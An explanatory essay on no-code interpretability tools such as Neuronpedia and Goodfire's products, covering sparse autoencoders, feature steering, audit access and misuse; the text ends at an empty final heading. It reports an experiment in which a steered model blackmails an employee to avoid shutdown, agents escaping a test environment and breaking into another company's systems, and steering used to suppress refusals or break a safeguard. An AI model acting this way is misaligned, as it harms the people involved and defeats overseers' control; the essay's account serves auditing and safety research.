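# No-code interpretability tools and who gets to audit AI models

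## What these tools do and what an auditor needs

No-code interpretability tools are websites and commercial products that show what happens inside a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, without requiring the user to write code. Some also let the user change the model's behaviour by dragging a slider. These tools grew out of mechanistic interpretability, a research field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design the training process, but the network acquires its abilities during training, and developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result.

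Suppose a journalist, an analyst at a regulator and a would-be abuser open the same web page, which offers one language model and a large set of labelled sliders. The journalist wants to know whether the model flatters its users, the analyst wants to know whether a company has described its chatbot truthfully, and the abuser wants text that the model normally refuses to write. All three could already type prompts and read the replies. The page also shows them which labelled concepts are active inside the model as it reads a sentence, and lets them turn one of those concepts up or down. Whether that helps the journalist and the analyst more than the abuser depends partly on what a slider does and partly on what examining a model requires.

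### From activations to labelled sliders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which the model's later steps use. Activations are hard to read directly. Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, the network's smallest computing units, but found that one neuron often responds to several kinds of thing.

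Most tools therefore look for directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation itself. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results measures how strongly the activation points in that direction. A feature is a direction that tends to go with a recognisable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, sets out the two hypotheses behind this idea. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions. The second is that they fit in more concepts than the activation has positions by using directions almost at right angles to one another.

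The standard instrument for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that someone trains on a model's activations. It rebuilds each activation h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, each z (zero or more) is how active that feature is, and b is a fixed offset. Training reduces both the squared gap between h and its reconstruction and a penalty on the total of the z values. The penalty drives most z values to zero. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. This sparsity makes a readable display possible, because a screen can show the few features that matter for a word and leave out the millions that are inactive.

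Afterwards, a person or another AI model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because it responded to mentions of the bridge.

A dictionary of this kind is incomplete. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest SAE never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept has therefore learned little about whether the model represents it. Finding a feature is also limited evidence of how the model behaves. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking, but warned that a model can know about lies without telling any. SAEs may also be replaced. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026)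 found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one part of the network form as sparse a set of features as SAEs do, so a tool could put its labels and sliders directly on neurons.

### What the slider does

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs:

h' = h + αd

The slider sets the number α. Suppose an activation has only three positions, h = (2, 1, 0), the feature direction is d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and α = 5. Then αd = (0, 3, 4), and h' = h + αd = (2, 4, 4). The strength along d rises from 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 to 0 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. The increase equals α because d has length 1. The model then computes its next word from h'. Its stored parameters don't change, and setting the slider back to zero restores the original behaviour.

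The change in the example is large by the standards of real use, since it stretches the activation from a length of about 2.2 to 6, a factor of about 2.7. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) stretched the activations of a small Qwen model by a factor of about 1.6 at the strongest setting they used for a single feature. Typical activation lengths also vary widely between models, from about 1,577 in that Qwen model to 35 in a Llama model, so a setting that barely changes the Qwen model's activations would overwhelm the Llama model's. A user can't see this difference in scale from a slider marked −10 to 10.

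Some effects of steering are easy to see. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) includes two demonstrations on Neuronpedia, a free public site for examining open models. One steering direction makes the model answer in German, and another makes it answer in capital letters.

Steering a feature can also have effects that do not match its label at all. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because the passages that activated it most contained statements such as "as an AI, I have no feelings". Unsteered, the model gave the disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When they turned the feature far up, the rate fell to zero. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, and only a minority of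 those answers were fully coherent. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, also passed some steered output whose variety of words had dropped to a third of normal. A user who moves a slider and sees strange text may therefore mistake damage caused by steering for a hidden trait of the model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a clearer example, using features from a close relative of the SAE. Two features became active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass, and both looked from their top passages like features for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other left the answer unchanged because that feature mostly concerned numerical colour codes in software. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar lookalikes and asked it to pick out the feature that would change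 the answer. Given only the top passages, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and random ordering would give 0.5. Telling it which later features each candidate feeds into improved the score to 0.381.

This is why it matters whether a tool only shows a model's internals (a reading interface) or also lets users change them (a steering interface). With a reading interface, a journalist can see that a "flattery" feature is active when the model praises a bad poem. But that is a correlation, which can easily mislead, as the grass example shows. To test whether the feature causes the praise, the journalist needs a steering interface to suppress the feature and see whether the praise stops.

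Abusers can use the same control. In another Anthropic experiment, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down, and it normally refused. Raising one "desperation" feature made it blackmail, while raising several similar-looking features had no effect. This result helps an auditor locate a cause of the dangerous behaviour, but it also gives anyone who wants that behaviour a setting to copy. Removing the sliders from a public page would keep abusers from using them there, but auditors would also lose their causal test.

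### Audits, red-teaming and kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit of a single model is a structured investigation of whether the model behaves as its developer claims or as a standard requires. Red-teaming is narrower and means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove that there are none, because nobody can try every input. A red-teamer and an abuser may type exactly the same thing but differ in what they do with the result.

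What an auditor can check depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into kinds, of which three matter most here:

- **Black-box access** covers inputs and outputs only. The auditor can run test questions, compare the replies that different groups of users get, and write attacks by hand.
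- **White-box access** covers the model's weights (the learned parameters that define it) and its activations. The auditor can search for features, steer, let a program optimise attacks, and train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers documents, training data, source code, internal test results and, in a fuller version, staff. The auditor can trace a fault to a decision, and compare a company's public account of its tests with its own records.

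Many levels of access lie between black-box and white-box. For instance, a developer might reveal only the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can pose as a conservative and then as a liberal and compare the replies, which may expose pandering but cannot rule it out. With white-box access, the auditor can test whether the user's politics are recoverable from the model's activations. If they are not, the model has no information about the user's politics to tailor its answers to, which is much stronger evidence against pandering. Outside-the-box access would let the auditor also check whether the training data rewarded agreement.

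A public steering page gives users limited white-box access. They can view and add to the activations of models the host has chosen, but they can't train those models further or see company records.

Deeper access helps more with some audit questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audits by training small networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied what each probe had access to. In the first audit, the probes estimated how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because unequal treatment is a property of the classifier's outputs.

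The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only the model's final decisions scored 0.50 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), regardless of the number of queries. Access to internal layers raised the score.

The third was to detect lies by four open language models. On average, access to the internal layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Training on a hundred transcripts with that layer gave a higher score (0.92) than training on three thousand without any internal layers (0.90). But the probes were trained mostly on models instructed to deceive, and on other kinds of lie, even the probes with the most access dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. More access also lowered some of the scores on these other lies.

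These were trained probes in a laboratory, so the numbers do not apply to a person using a slider. But they suggest that an analyst checking for bias may need a large query allowance more than access to the model's internals, while one who suspects a company of faking its answers needs internals that only the company can supply.

### The skill barrier and the access barrier

Outsiders face two barriers to examining a model's internals. They may not know how to do it (the skill barrier), and they may not be allowed to (the access barrier).

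In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) address the skill barrier. They argue that the complexity of interpretability methods shuts out developers, policymakers and experts in other fields, and they built a web application in which an AI model explains each chart in plain language. Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried it for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each of its three pages. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because scores this high leave little room for differences between the groups to show, and even computer science students who are new to language models have more technical training than most journalists. An automatic check also failed to confirm 9 of the 68 claims in the explanations for one type of chart.

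Understanding a chart is also easier than choosing the right slider. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents could find the best feature for a given concept among 131,072 in a Google model. The most selective agent chose features that distinguished the concept from similar material nearly as well as an expert's choices did (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). At steering, the best agent scored 31.5 against the expert's 57.8. A no-code interface that accepts plain-language requests could use such an agent for the search, but the agent's weakness at finding features for steering would slow down auditors and abusers alike.

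Hardware is a further obstacle. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2024) note that just running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of specialised memory. They built a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), so that researchers could run experiments on large open models remotely. NDIF now offers Workbench, a web application that needs no coding, though NDIF's publicly funded computing is for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. A host that pays for the machines and provides a no-code interface can remove the hardware problem and much of the skill problem.

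No interface design removes the access barrier. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has already lowered it for everyone, including people who would abuse the model. A closed model's standard commercial API returns text but not activations, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual result, in which external researchers often work from outputs while a company's own teams may see everything. Only the owner of the weights, or a law that binds the owner, can give outside researchers more access.

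Neither skill nor a better dashboard makes up for limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

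The web page lets the journalist look inside an open model without learning to program. The analyst gets practice and perhaps a hypothesis, but still can't see inside the chatbot under examination if it is closed. The abuser can do things that used to require more skill, though how much this adds depends on what prompts and downloads already made easy.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a feature browser and a hacking tool.

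*Who became able to act?* A tool may let people examine or alter a system when they previously could not, or it may only help existing specialists work faster. The number of visitors to a site is not enough to tell which has happened. The student trial by Eidt and Feldhus is relevant to this question but not to the others.

An audit finding should be a fact about the model's behaviour that holds up under testing. An alarming label on a feature is not enough, because labels often don't match the effects features have on behaviour.

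A problem gets fixed only if someone with the power to change the system hears of it and acts. The owner of a closed model can correct it for all users at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A fair assessment of misuse compares what people did with the tool to what the same people could have done without it. A lack of reported misuse is reassuring only if someone could have noticed it, which is more likely on a website that logs its users than on a private computer running a downloaded model.

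## Neuronpedia, a free public site for examining open models

Neuronpedia is the existing site closest to the page of labelled sliders that the journalist, the analyst and the abuser opened. It is free, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says users need no setup or graphics processor of their own. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site, and the organisation Decode Research runs it with money from Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and other funders.

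Lin started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early and very small OpenAI model. It was also a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read passages that activated a neuron and wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to, which a language model then scored. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin originally hoped for mass participation, and wrote on a Manifund funding page, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, of building something that "redirects the energy of millions of humans" into AI safety. One commenter there enjoyed the game but couldn't see how naming neurons would help, and asked why the network couldn't write the explanations itself.

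In early 2024 Lin closed the game because it served one narrow research question and rebuilt the site for interpretability researchers. The game's scores are still some of the better evidence that amateurs can contribute to this kind of work. But the players were competing with a 2023 model, and the scores measured how well an explanation fitted the neuron's activity, not how the neuron affected the model's behaviour.

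Lin released the site's code in March 2025, when it covered 11 models. Neuronpedia now has 40 models, 50 million searchable features and other directions, and more than five terabytes of data. The models range from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek V4 Flash and include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

### A session on the site

Suppose the journalist wants to know how Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, represents grants and funding. Typing those words into the search box brings up features whose labels have a similar meaning. One Neuronpedia feature page has three labels, each written by a different AI model: "terms related to funding and grants", "financial grants or funding" and "grant and funding". A feature page also shows which passages activated the feature most, which next words the feature makes more likely, and how often it is active.

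The journalist can then type a new sentence and see which words activate the feature. A good test includes one sentence that uses "grant" in another sense, such as "I grant that you are right," and one that describes a grant without using the word, such as "the foundation paid for her research." If the feature activates on the first but not the second, the label is misleading.

Users steer models on a separate page, following the steps in Neuronpedia's *Steering* guide. They pick a model, search for a feature, move its slider and send a message. The default model's reply appears on the left and the steered model's on the right, and a button creates a link for sharing the chat. Users can make up to 240 steering requests an hour, enough to explore for an afternoon or run a small experiment. A single pair of replies may differ by chance because models usually choose their words partly at random,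 so testing a feature's effect takes repeated comparisons.

By default, a negative slider setting subtracts a fixed amount along the feature's direction, whether or not the feature was active, although the guide describes this as removing the feature. In the earlier three-number example, the activation had a strength of 0.6 along that direction, so a setting of −5 would take it to −4.4, well past zero. An alternative method in the advanced settings multiplies the part of the activation along that direction by the slider's number, so 0 deletes the feature and 1 changes nothing. Under the default method, 0 changes nothing, so someone who switches methods without noticing the difference will misread the results.

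### Tracing one answer

A feature page covers one feature, but a model's next word depends on many, so the site also draws attribution graphs. These diagrams run from the words of a prompt, through the features they activate, to the likely next words. The software comes from *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which connects a code library to Neuronpedia's no-code page so that people can trace circuits "regardless of technical experience or compute availability". A user types some text, presses a button and gets a graph within seconds.

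Each line in the graph has a number for how strongly one item directly affects another. To calculate these numbers, the software replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but predicts that part's output from its input. It also freezes the model's attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word. With attention and a few other steps frozen, each feature's input is a weighted sum of what came before, so the software can compute every contribution exactly. The full graph is too dense to read, so the user chooses how much of the total influence to keep and the software drops the rest. In one example, Gemma 2 2B continues a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet". One feature in the graph is active at the ends of plural subjects, which is the information required to choose "are" instead of "is".

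Hanna and colleagues point out that, because attention is frozen, the graphs often miss the features that determine which earlier words the model draws on. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce appears as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. If much of the influence flows through these nodes, the graph may leave out the mechanism that matters. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a newer kind of graph that includes attention, for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Since August 2025, Neuronpedia has also let users steer from within a graph.

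The Jacobian Lens, which the site added in July 2026, gives a quicker view. It builds on the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's final word-choosing step to an activation from an earlier layer to show which words the activation is closest to. The logit lens often returns nonsense for early layers because they arrange information differently from the last one. The Jacobian Lens corrects for this with a mapping fitted to each model in advance. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Neuronpedia demonstrates the lens by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens shows "spiders" as its top entry partway through the computation. Users can also swap one concept for another and see whether the answer changes. In smaller models it was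 easy to overdo the swap, and users had to restrict it to fewer layers.

Outside opinion on the lens is mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it a straightforward upgrade to the logit lens. *J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens performed worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. These models are old and very small, so the failure may not carry over to a current 27-billion-parameter model. Still, a novice can't tell from the display whether the lens works well on the model they are examining.

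The site's most readable display uses natural language autoencoders (NLAs). An NLA is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. The user picks a word in a chat and gets an explanation in plain English. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, list two models for the demo, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour. They also warn that NLAs confabulate, so the explanations can be wrong, and they ask contributors for reliable tests. I expect beginners to find fluent prose harder to doubt than a list of highlighted words, though this would need to be tested with users.

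### Closed models

All of these live functions need the model's weights. In June 2025 the site's menu also included graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed commercial model. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) explains that these graphs came ready-made from Anthropic's own paper, though a visitor could easily have concluded that the site could look inside the model. Visitors could click through the Claude graphs, but they could generate graphs for their own prompts only on Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise offered the method for open-weight models.

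All 40 models on the site's list still have public weights, so visitors still can't analyse any closed model live. A developer could upload more graphs of a closed model, since Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* page lets outsiders add graphs and create entries for new models. But the developer would then choose the prompts, and an analyst who suspects that a company has misdescribed its chatbot needs to choose their own.

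Even when a model's weights are open, visitors can't always test its features on new text. Han's *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct* provides features that visitors can only browse, because Neuronpedia has not enabled live analysis for them.

### How far to trust a label

A novice depends on labels more than an expert does, because the search box finds features by their labels. AI models write most of the labels, and Lin acknowledges that these are often wrong. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was labelled as a mix of locations, political words and code. A newer labelling method, which also uses the words a feature makes more likely, produced the label "cities". For another feature, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could only suggest "citation numbers", although the next token after every top passage was "8". The newer method produced the label "say 8".

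These mistakes happen because what activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, as in the grass example. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this difference in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, using 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They listed the 20 words most closely tied to each feature's direction. A feature's input score was the share of its top activating words that appeared on the list. For its output score, they greatly amplified the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the listed words became. Features rarely scored high on both. Early-layer features mostly responded to input, while late-layer features mostly affected output.

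Users who steer a model with a slider can't always predict the effect from a feature's label. One early-layer feature was active on the word "primary", and its label would look accurate on a feature page. Moderate steering with it had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeatedly output "school". Steering with a late-layer feature for "hair" at the right strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

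Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tried the rest on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that compares ways of making a model write about a given concept. SAE steering had done badly there. The scores below are for Gemma 2 9B, on a scale where 2 is the maximum:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| SAE steering, as AxBench first reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
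| SAE steering by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct when compared with AxBench's original figures. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31, so some of the gain came from other differences in set-up. AxBench's assessment of SAEs was therefore too harsh, but prompts still ranked above sliders. This is also relevant to misuse, because typing a request works better than steering for getting a model to write about a topic. AxBench did not test whether steering is better at overcoming a refusal.

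Choosing features by their output doesn't remove the problem, because a feature's effect can change with the slider's position. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had turned up a "self-disclaimer" feature in a Qwen model and got answers in a philosopher's voice. They found a clearer example in Gemma 2 2B, where they turned down a feature whose label also concerned AI disclaimers. They asked three open-ended questions and collected 12 answers to each at every setting. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as the label would suggest, but the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The text was almost as varied as normal, and 88.9% of the answers passed a strict repetition check, so a user would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

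The study doesn't establish how common this is. A screen of the 50 top-ranked features in the Qwen model found no other clean case, but this was mainly because settings strong enough to change the model's style also damaged its text.

Moving several sliders at once, which Neuronpedia allows, can also have effects that the features' labels don't suggest. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen picked three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when they turned down any one of the three. When they turned down all three together, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Across all the test questions, this happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with none of 360 when they turned down other sets of three features by the same amount.

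Steering a model with a well-chosen feature still requires the right strength. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to make a Llama model keep bringing up the tower, found that the best strength was around half the length of a typical activation at that layer, and that the workable range was narrow. A beginner can find a strength that works by trial and error, but a failed first attempt is very little evidence about the model.

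### Red-teaming, private copies and the site's record

Neuronpedia has taken some steps towards public testing. Its developers built a red-teaming prototype with a few changes to the steering page, and Lin wrote in 2025 that they could easily have extended it to topics such as deception and violence. In January 2026 they invited visitors to attack a safeguard. The demo, by Lu et al. (2026), in *Assistant Axis*, places the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B next to a version whose activations are capped along one direction, which is meant to keep the model in its role as an assistant. Sample chats cover isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) encouraged people to try their own chats and share the results, and conceded that the safeguard was "not unbreakable". A visitor who breaks it has found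 a weakness in an experimental method, but anyone can already run the model without that safeguard.

Since March 2025, anyone has also been able to run a private copy of Neuronpedia with their own model and data. In August 2026 the project released interp-engine, the software that now runs its analyses. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that it offers 34 standard points for reading or changing a model's activations, that the developers checked its output on more than 50 models, and that on DeepSeek V4 Flash it handles over 40 times as much work as the usual software library. A companion tool recommends suitable hardware.

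Lin expects many people to use interp-engine through AI agents, by adding a line to their prompt telling the agent to use the library. This may matter more for non-programmers than the website does. If an agent writes the code, a journalist can run experiments that no web page offers, on any supported open model, provided someone pays for the hardware. An abuser gets the same help, and a private copy has no hourly limit and no operator who could notice the abuse.

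Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) bans illegal use and adds, "We're not sure how you could use Neuronpedia to do anything illegal". It also says the site may ban people who abuse other users. It sets no limits on what a steered model may write. The site saves steering results, mainly so that pages load faster. The operator could check these for misuse, but the policy doesn't mention doing so. Other visitors can't browse the results unless the user shares a link.

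Few figures are available on who uses the site. By mid-June 2025, about two weeks after the graph tool's launch, users had generated almost 5,000 graphs, and the site had handled a record 100,000 API calls in a day. API calls are requests from software, so they suggest use by programmers more than by people clicking through pages. The projects Neuronpedia features also come mostly from people who write code, such as a machine-learning practitioner with a background in the physical sciences who built a tool for finding recurring patterns in the graphs. In October 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab on Drift Calibrator, an interface from the lab's research on how people use such displays.

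Neuronpedia's posts and documentation record no case in which an outsider used the site to find a fault that a developer then fixed, and no misuse either. The lack of reported fixes is more informative than the lack of reported misuse, because people who find faults usually want to publish them, while someone who steers a model into writing abusive text has good reason to keep quiet.

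## Goodfire's public steering tool and its replacement by a product on request

Neuronpedia sets few limits on who may steer a model or what the steered model may write. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools and research, first launched a similar public page, but with filters. It later withdrew the page and introduced a paid product for people who build models.

### The 2024 preview

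On 25 September 2024, Goodfire opened a chat page built around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* presents the page as a way for people to learn, by using it, "what interpretability techniques can and cannot do". The company had trained an SAE on the model's layer 19 activations, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

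Instead of leaving users to search by label, Goodfire's page suggested the features that seemed to have contributed most to the model's reply. For a given word in the reply, the software calculated a score for each feature i:

aᵢ = Σₜ ∂(s − s̄)/∂zₜᵢ

Here s is the model's score for the word it chose, s̄ is its average score for all possible next words, and zₜᵢ is how active the feature was at token t. The fraction measures how much a tiny increase in the feature would favour the chosen word, and the sum adds this up over the conversation. Subtracting the average keeps out features that raise the score of every word. This method partly avoids misleading labels because it ranks features by their effect on the output. But it estimates the effect of a tiny change, and users often move a slider far enough that the estimate may not hold.

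Moving the slider replaced the feature's activity z with a new value z′ and left everything the SAE had failed to capture as it was:

h' = h + (z′ − z)d

The slider ran from the highest activity Goodfire had recorded for that feature down to the negative of that number. If the highest recorded activity was 8 and the feature currently stood at 2, the top of the slider would add 6 along the feature's direction and the bottom would subtract 10. Tying the range to each feature made the settings easier to compare than they would have been on a fixed scale of −10 to 10.

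As on Neuronpedia, only a narrow range of strengths worked well. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, offers an explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview from later in 2026. He says models store some concepts along curves, while a slider moves in a straight line. For example, the days of the week form a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Friday is about 22% of the radius from the centre, far from any day. Such activations rarely occur in the model, so its output breaks down. Goodfire now gets better results by steering along the curve.

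Goodfire also reported that some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour normally took one feature, but preventing one frequently took several, because the SAE had learned near-duplicates. If a journalist auditing a model turns down one "flattery" feature and a duplicate keeps the flattery going, the journalist might wrongly conclude that the first feature plays no part in it. An abuser who wants to suppress refusals faces the same difficulty, though not one who wants to amplify a behaviour.

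Claude wrote the slider labels, and many of the most influential features got unhelpful ones. These features were often active on punctuation or on the special tokens that mark the parts of a chat, so Claude named the token and missed the information the model was storing there.

### Filters and terms of use

Before the launch, Goodfire added moderation to remove "a significant portion" of harmful features and of the sample texts shown with them. It also filtered users' prompts and the model's replies. The filter on replies could catch harmful effects that weren't apparent from a feature's label.

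The filters also hindered red-teaming, because testing whether a model can be pushed into dangerous behaviour requires the features most closely connected with that behaviour. Goodfire itself expected steering to reveal jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and hidden capabilities, and it worked with Haize Labs, a red-teaming company. But even in 2024, the removed features, the most sensitive part of the tool, were available only to safety researchers who emailed Goodfire to ask for them, and Goodfire decided who counted as a safety researcher.

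Goodfire's *Terms of Use* (2024), last changed four days before the launch, allowed only personal, non-commercial use of its website, so a journalist on assignment would have had reason to worry about using it. Users owned the model's replies, but the terms restricted republishing the site's own material, which could include the feature labels needed to explain a finding. The terms also banned automated access, so users who followed them would have had to repeat each steering test by hand. Goodfire could end anyone's access for any reason or none.

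### Ember, image painting and a released autoencoder

Goodfire then built Ember, a platform for programmers. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A* (2025) describes it as giving "direct, programmable access" to a model's internals. According to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of startups, users could search for features or describe the behaviour they wanted in a short prompt to a function called Auto Steer, which picked the features, set their strengths and returned the settings for use in a program. Auto Steer handled the part that novices find hardest, but using the result still required some code.

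Paint With Ember, from 2025, required no code. It used Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo, an open image generator, and replaced most of the text prompt with a canvas. Users could paint a concept onto part of the image, drag it elsewhere or change what it contained, as Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains. One example shows a boat edited to look less like a sailboat and more like a ship with large sails.

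The model divides an image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches, and Goodfire's SAE describes each patch with 10,240 possible features. Hundreds may be active in one image, far too many to paint with. The app therefore grouped them by approximating the table of feature activity, F, as the product of two smaller tables:

F ≈ WC

F has 256 rows, one for each patch, and 10,240 columns. If the user works with five concepts, W has five columns, which record how strongly each concept appears in each patch. C has five rows, which record the features that make up each concept. Neither table has negative entries. Painting and dragging change W, and turning the sailboat into a ship changes C.

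A "cat head" concept made by grouping many features produced a cat's head, but its single strongest feature produced an odd creature. Language tools that offer one slider per feature may split concepts in the same way, and a slightly wrong paragraph is harder to spot than a wrong picture.

Goodfire published the image SAE along with the app. It also released an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger language model than the one in the first preview.

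By February 2026 Goodfire had deprecated the demo interface and the API. The one-sentence notice it added to its 2024 post gives no reason.

### Silico

Goodfire launched Silico, its current product, on 30 April 2026. It replaces the sliders with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a model and reports the results. Goodfire calls the agent a "model neuroscientist" on its page *Build AI models the way you write software*. The agent can look for signs of poor training, trace a failure to its cause, or check whether a prediction depends on a coincidental pattern in the data. The page had a "Request Access" button and invited companies that train or fine-tune models to get in touch.

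Goodfire later added a subscription. The Cognitive Revolution gives the price as $1,000 a month per seat, while Goodfire's research contracts can cost a million dollars or more. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution the fee covered about five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out at roughly $23 to $46 each. All customers paid half price for the first two months, and researchers in AI safety and the life sciences could apply for grants. Verdantix, an analyst firm, lists a macOS download for individual researchers and a version that companies can run on their own infrastructure. By September 2026, the menu above Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) had links for research access and for requesting a demo.

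Balsam describes results well beyond what the old sliders could do. In one example, taken from a public collection of strange model behaviour, models were asked whether a person who had had four drinks should drive home others who had had eight. They consistently answered yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the error to a single neuron that responded too weakly to the number of drinks, and turning it up corrected the answer with no side effects. An audit should produce findings like this, which identify a harmful behaviour and test its cause. Balsam still considers steering a poor permanent repair, and would prefer to train the model so that the neuron responds correctly.

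People outside Goodfire have also used Silico for research. Cameron Berg, an early user, inserted concepts into models' activations and asked the models about them. The models apparently could not tell whether anything had been inserted, but they answered accurately when asked what it was. Berg doesn't work for the developer but was already a researcher in the field.

Silico removes much of the programming, but its users still need to judge the agent's work. Balsam warns that an agent can be brilliant and still "miss a really important detail" that invalidates the whole result. He advises researchers to practise debugging and learn when to challenge an agent. A novice who can't do this may produce a polished report of a false finding, which is harder to spot than the garbled text that results from setting a steering slider too high.

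### Whom the gate lets in

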